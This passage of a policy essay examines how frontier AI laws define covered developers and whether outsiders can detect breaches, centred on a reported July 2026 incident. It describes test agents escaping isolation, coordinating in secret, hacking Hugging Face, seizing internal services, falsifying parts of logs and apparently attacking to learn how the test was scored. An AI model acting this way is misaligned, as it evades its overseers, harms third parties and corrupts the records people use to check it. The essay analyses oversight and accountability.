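Banks and insurers already face rules that depend on their size, because the risk of what they sell depends heavily on how they run the business. The comparison seems fair for an AI company that keeps changing its models and watching for attacks, but it is weaker for one that publishes a model's weights, since it can't control what happens to them afterwards. The spending rule could also miss an efficient developer, because as algorithms improve, a company might reach the frontier for well under $1 billion a year.

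Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. Developers already use them in their safety frameworks, and the government's classified cyber benchmark is one. But testers can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet, so a rule that relied only on test results would do little to govern precautions during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one. Compute or spending could therefore determine which developers have to test, and the results could determine what they do next.

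### Who escapes each test

Alder, the hypothetical company from earlier, has revenue of $600 million and trained its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose it spends $500 million a year on AI and its model is very good at hacking. Birch is a new laboratory with no sales. It spends $3 billion a year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP that is bad at hacking. Cedar is a software company that earns $2 billion a year and spends $400 million of it on AI. It used distillation and only 4 × 10^25 FLOP to build a model that is as good at hacking as Alder's.

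| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Dangerous hacking ability | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

Each company has a reason to prefer a test that exempts it. The largest developers would probably meet all five tests, but they could still gain from a low threshold because it would burden small rivals more. Sacks reportedly objected on these grounds to a proposed threshold of 10^25, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. The objection is stronger if companies that cross the threshold must pay for an annual audit than if they must only publish a short report.

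Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it avoids this problem. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments", which he said would spare start-ups. The bill's audit and safety framework requirements would spare them, but a start-up that crossed the 10^26 training compute threshold would still have to report on new models and incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft had a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers.

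California's first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, which favours compute or spending over capability tests. It must also follow any definition Congress adopts, as far as that fits the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its present threshold, California would have less reason to recommend a lower one, even if models like Cedar's became common.

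## Can outsiders detect and punish a breach?

A law that covers the right models can still achieve little if nobody outside the company notices a breach or can punish the company for it. The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible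 tasks, and METR thinks they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, but it needed OpenAI's records to establish who was responsible. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had carried it out. It had already called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after an alert on its own systems, OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably the attackers. It told the public on 21 July.

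OpenAI had much earlier warnings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed this kind of activity around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the activity that led to the attack. The leaders of incident response had not yet understood that the agents were working together.

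Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted these signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI had the evidence for almost eight weeks before anyone connected it to Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, sources told Reuters that OpenAI often ran many tests at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. An outsider with less access would probably have struggled more.

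Another case involved an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later.

### What METR could see

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate the Hugging Face attack. The researchers agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first escapes in May and the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

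OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work and spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't run the main model or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

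More access improved the investigation. The investigators had only about 285 records for their first two visits and received most of the rest on the third. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the investigators learned some of the most important facts, such as how the agents organised themselves, only on their last day. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit.

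The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records, apparently as experiments. METR found no large-scale tampering but could not rule it out. An inspector who only reads a company's logs may therefore miss something even if the company is honest.

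METR did not charge OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its need for future access may have influenced it more than money did. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

In the New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

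METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents involving AI agents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. It has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

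Developers can object that every outsider with access is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed security incidents of its own. In one, in March, someone used a researcher's badly secured application to steal a key to METR's account for publicly available models. METR said the attackers could in principle also have accessed some sensitive model outputs, though it believed they had not seen them. This risk justifies requiring evaluators to have strong security, but it is a weak reason to stop them from asking whether OpenAI responded properly.

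### Did any law require a report?

Outsiders probably can't detect and punish a breach in the United States. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the laws in California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena think the attack they examine arguably failed to meet this definition, mainly because it caused no injuries and little financial loss. New York's law was also not yet in force.

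California officials agreed. Jonathan Snow, of the office that receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of these laws is that a developer may not have to report an incident until it understands what the incident means. Finding out whether a model was being deceptive or has become more dangerous often takes an investigation. Even a compulsory report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone gets hurt, and would let regulators demand more detail.

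A broader duty to report any loss of control, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, could have helped most in May. If it had been in force and OpenAI had reported the first escapes within 72 hours of noticing them, the government could have learned of them about six weeks before the attack. But the duty would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the escapes as a loss of control and the government had acted on the report.

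Scott Wiener believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though as its author he has an interest in saying so. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

It is less clear whether the EU's rules required a report. They apply to models that companies offer in Europe, but about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

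### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a fine, but four months is a short time to investigate a large company and hear its defence.

California's record of enforcing SB 53 is hard to judge because much of it is secret. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Developers submit incident reports confidentially, and the act exempts them from California's public records law (text on Counsel Stack), so the public can't tell how many the state has received. As of early December 2026, no penalty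 under SB 53 appears to be public.

California has acted against OpenAI under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the company, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He claims that the attack was one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

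Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. An unfair competition case can rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 may still be relevant. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a court can order OpenAI to fix the problem, which could matter more than a $1 million penalty.

The lawsuit also shows a problem with voluntary disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, and OpenAI had described many of those signs in its own report. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies which volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that say little. Unless the law requires all developers to report, their lawyers may advise them to publish less.

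The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that as of 1 October the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. On 14 October, it sent both companies demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. As of early December, no finding against either company appears to be public.

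The FTC could treat a broken safety pledge as a deceptive practice if it showed that the pledge was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. For instance, if a company advertised that staff constantly monitored its tests, internal records could prove the claim false. The FTC's request for marketing materials would help it compare such claims with the records, though it has not said that it will treat broken pledges this way.

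The theory works against a company that secretly breaks a pledge, but much less well against one that announces a weaker policy before acting on it, as Anthropic did in February. It also protects consumers, who may not be the people most at risk from a cyberattack. And the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates it.

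States can use similar laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Curi reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps lead, has announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents. Without a statute behind this demand, it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

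Congress has achieved less so far. Members have demanded important records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. Unlike a caucus, the committees that Democrats will control from January can compel companies to answer, and the party has signalled that it will examine how AI companies disclose incidents.

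### Who could do the checking

Lawsuits come after something has gone wrong. A breach that hasn't yet harmed anyone is more likely to be discovered if someone is already checking the developer's work. The table lists the main candidates for doing this checking. The staff and budget figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they may have changed.

| Checker | Resources | Access | Who pays | Can it stop a release? |
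|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) | Whatever developers agree to | British government | No |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | Voluntary agreements with developers | US government | No, though its parent department used export law to halt Fable 5 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025), only some of whom work on frontier models | Legal powers to demand information and evaluate models | EU | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
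| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Three people for six days in the Hugging Face case | Whatever the developer agrees to | Donors or the developer | No |
| Licensed auditors under the FRONTIER Act | None yet, because the bill has not passed | Enough to judge a developer's safety plan, if the bill passes | The developer | No, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency |

Only the EU combines a legal right of access with the power to remove a model from the market, but its AI Office must supervise companies with far more money and staff. The British and American institutes can develop expertise, but a developer unhappy with their findings could stop cooperating. The EU may soon know more about American models than the US government does. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that sign an agreement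 to protect it.

Evaluators who work inside a company all year, as Amodei has proposed, would solve some of the problems METR faced. METR's team arrived 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An embedded evaluator could have asked in May why agents were reaching the internet. But OpenAI's own staff saw the warnings and let the tests continue, so an evaluator would also have needed a way to raise an objection with the board or a regulator.

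### Lenient auditors

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their auditors, so strict auditors could lose clients. A government could remove this incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that every large developer pays into. It could also send a second team to repeat some of the audits.

Another industry provides good evidence for this approach. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. A 2013 study by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecking their readings. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

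Frontier AI would be harder to audit this way. A second inspector can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney again, but honest experts may disagree about whether a safety plan is good enough. Few people are qualified to do the audits, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Randomly assigning auditors would still help with questions of fact, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised.

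The Federation of American Scientists wants to involve federally funded research centres in classified tests. These centres would have less reason to please developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the centres would depend on the government rather than on developers, which could be a problem if officials wanted a particular model approved or delayed for political reasons.

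Audits also depend on how much testing developers do. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer required to report only what its risk assessments reveal has a reason to assess less if no law specifies how thorough those assessments must be. Even a strict auditor could then have very few tests to check. Minimum testing requirements would reduce this problem.

### How governments and developers compare

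The table compares developers' own rules with government rules, as of early December 2026.

| Question | Developers' own rules | Government rules |
|---|---|---|
| How is a rule chosen? | Company leaders write it, sometimes with the board's approval | Legislators vote on it, or officials write it under existing powers, sometimes in secret |
| How fast can it change? | Within weeks or even days, in either direction | Usually over months or years, though an emergency order can take effect within hours |
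| What triggers it? | Usually a dangerous capability that the company finds in its own tests | Usually training compute, revenue or a defined incident; for chips, their performance and the buyer |
| Who checks? | Staff, and outsiders whom the company invites | Regulators, prosecutors and courts, who often depend on the company's own records |
| What does a breach cost? | Trust and customers, plus a possible lawsuit if the company misled people | Fines, court orders or loss of a market, and prison for the worst export offences, but only if someone can prove the breach |
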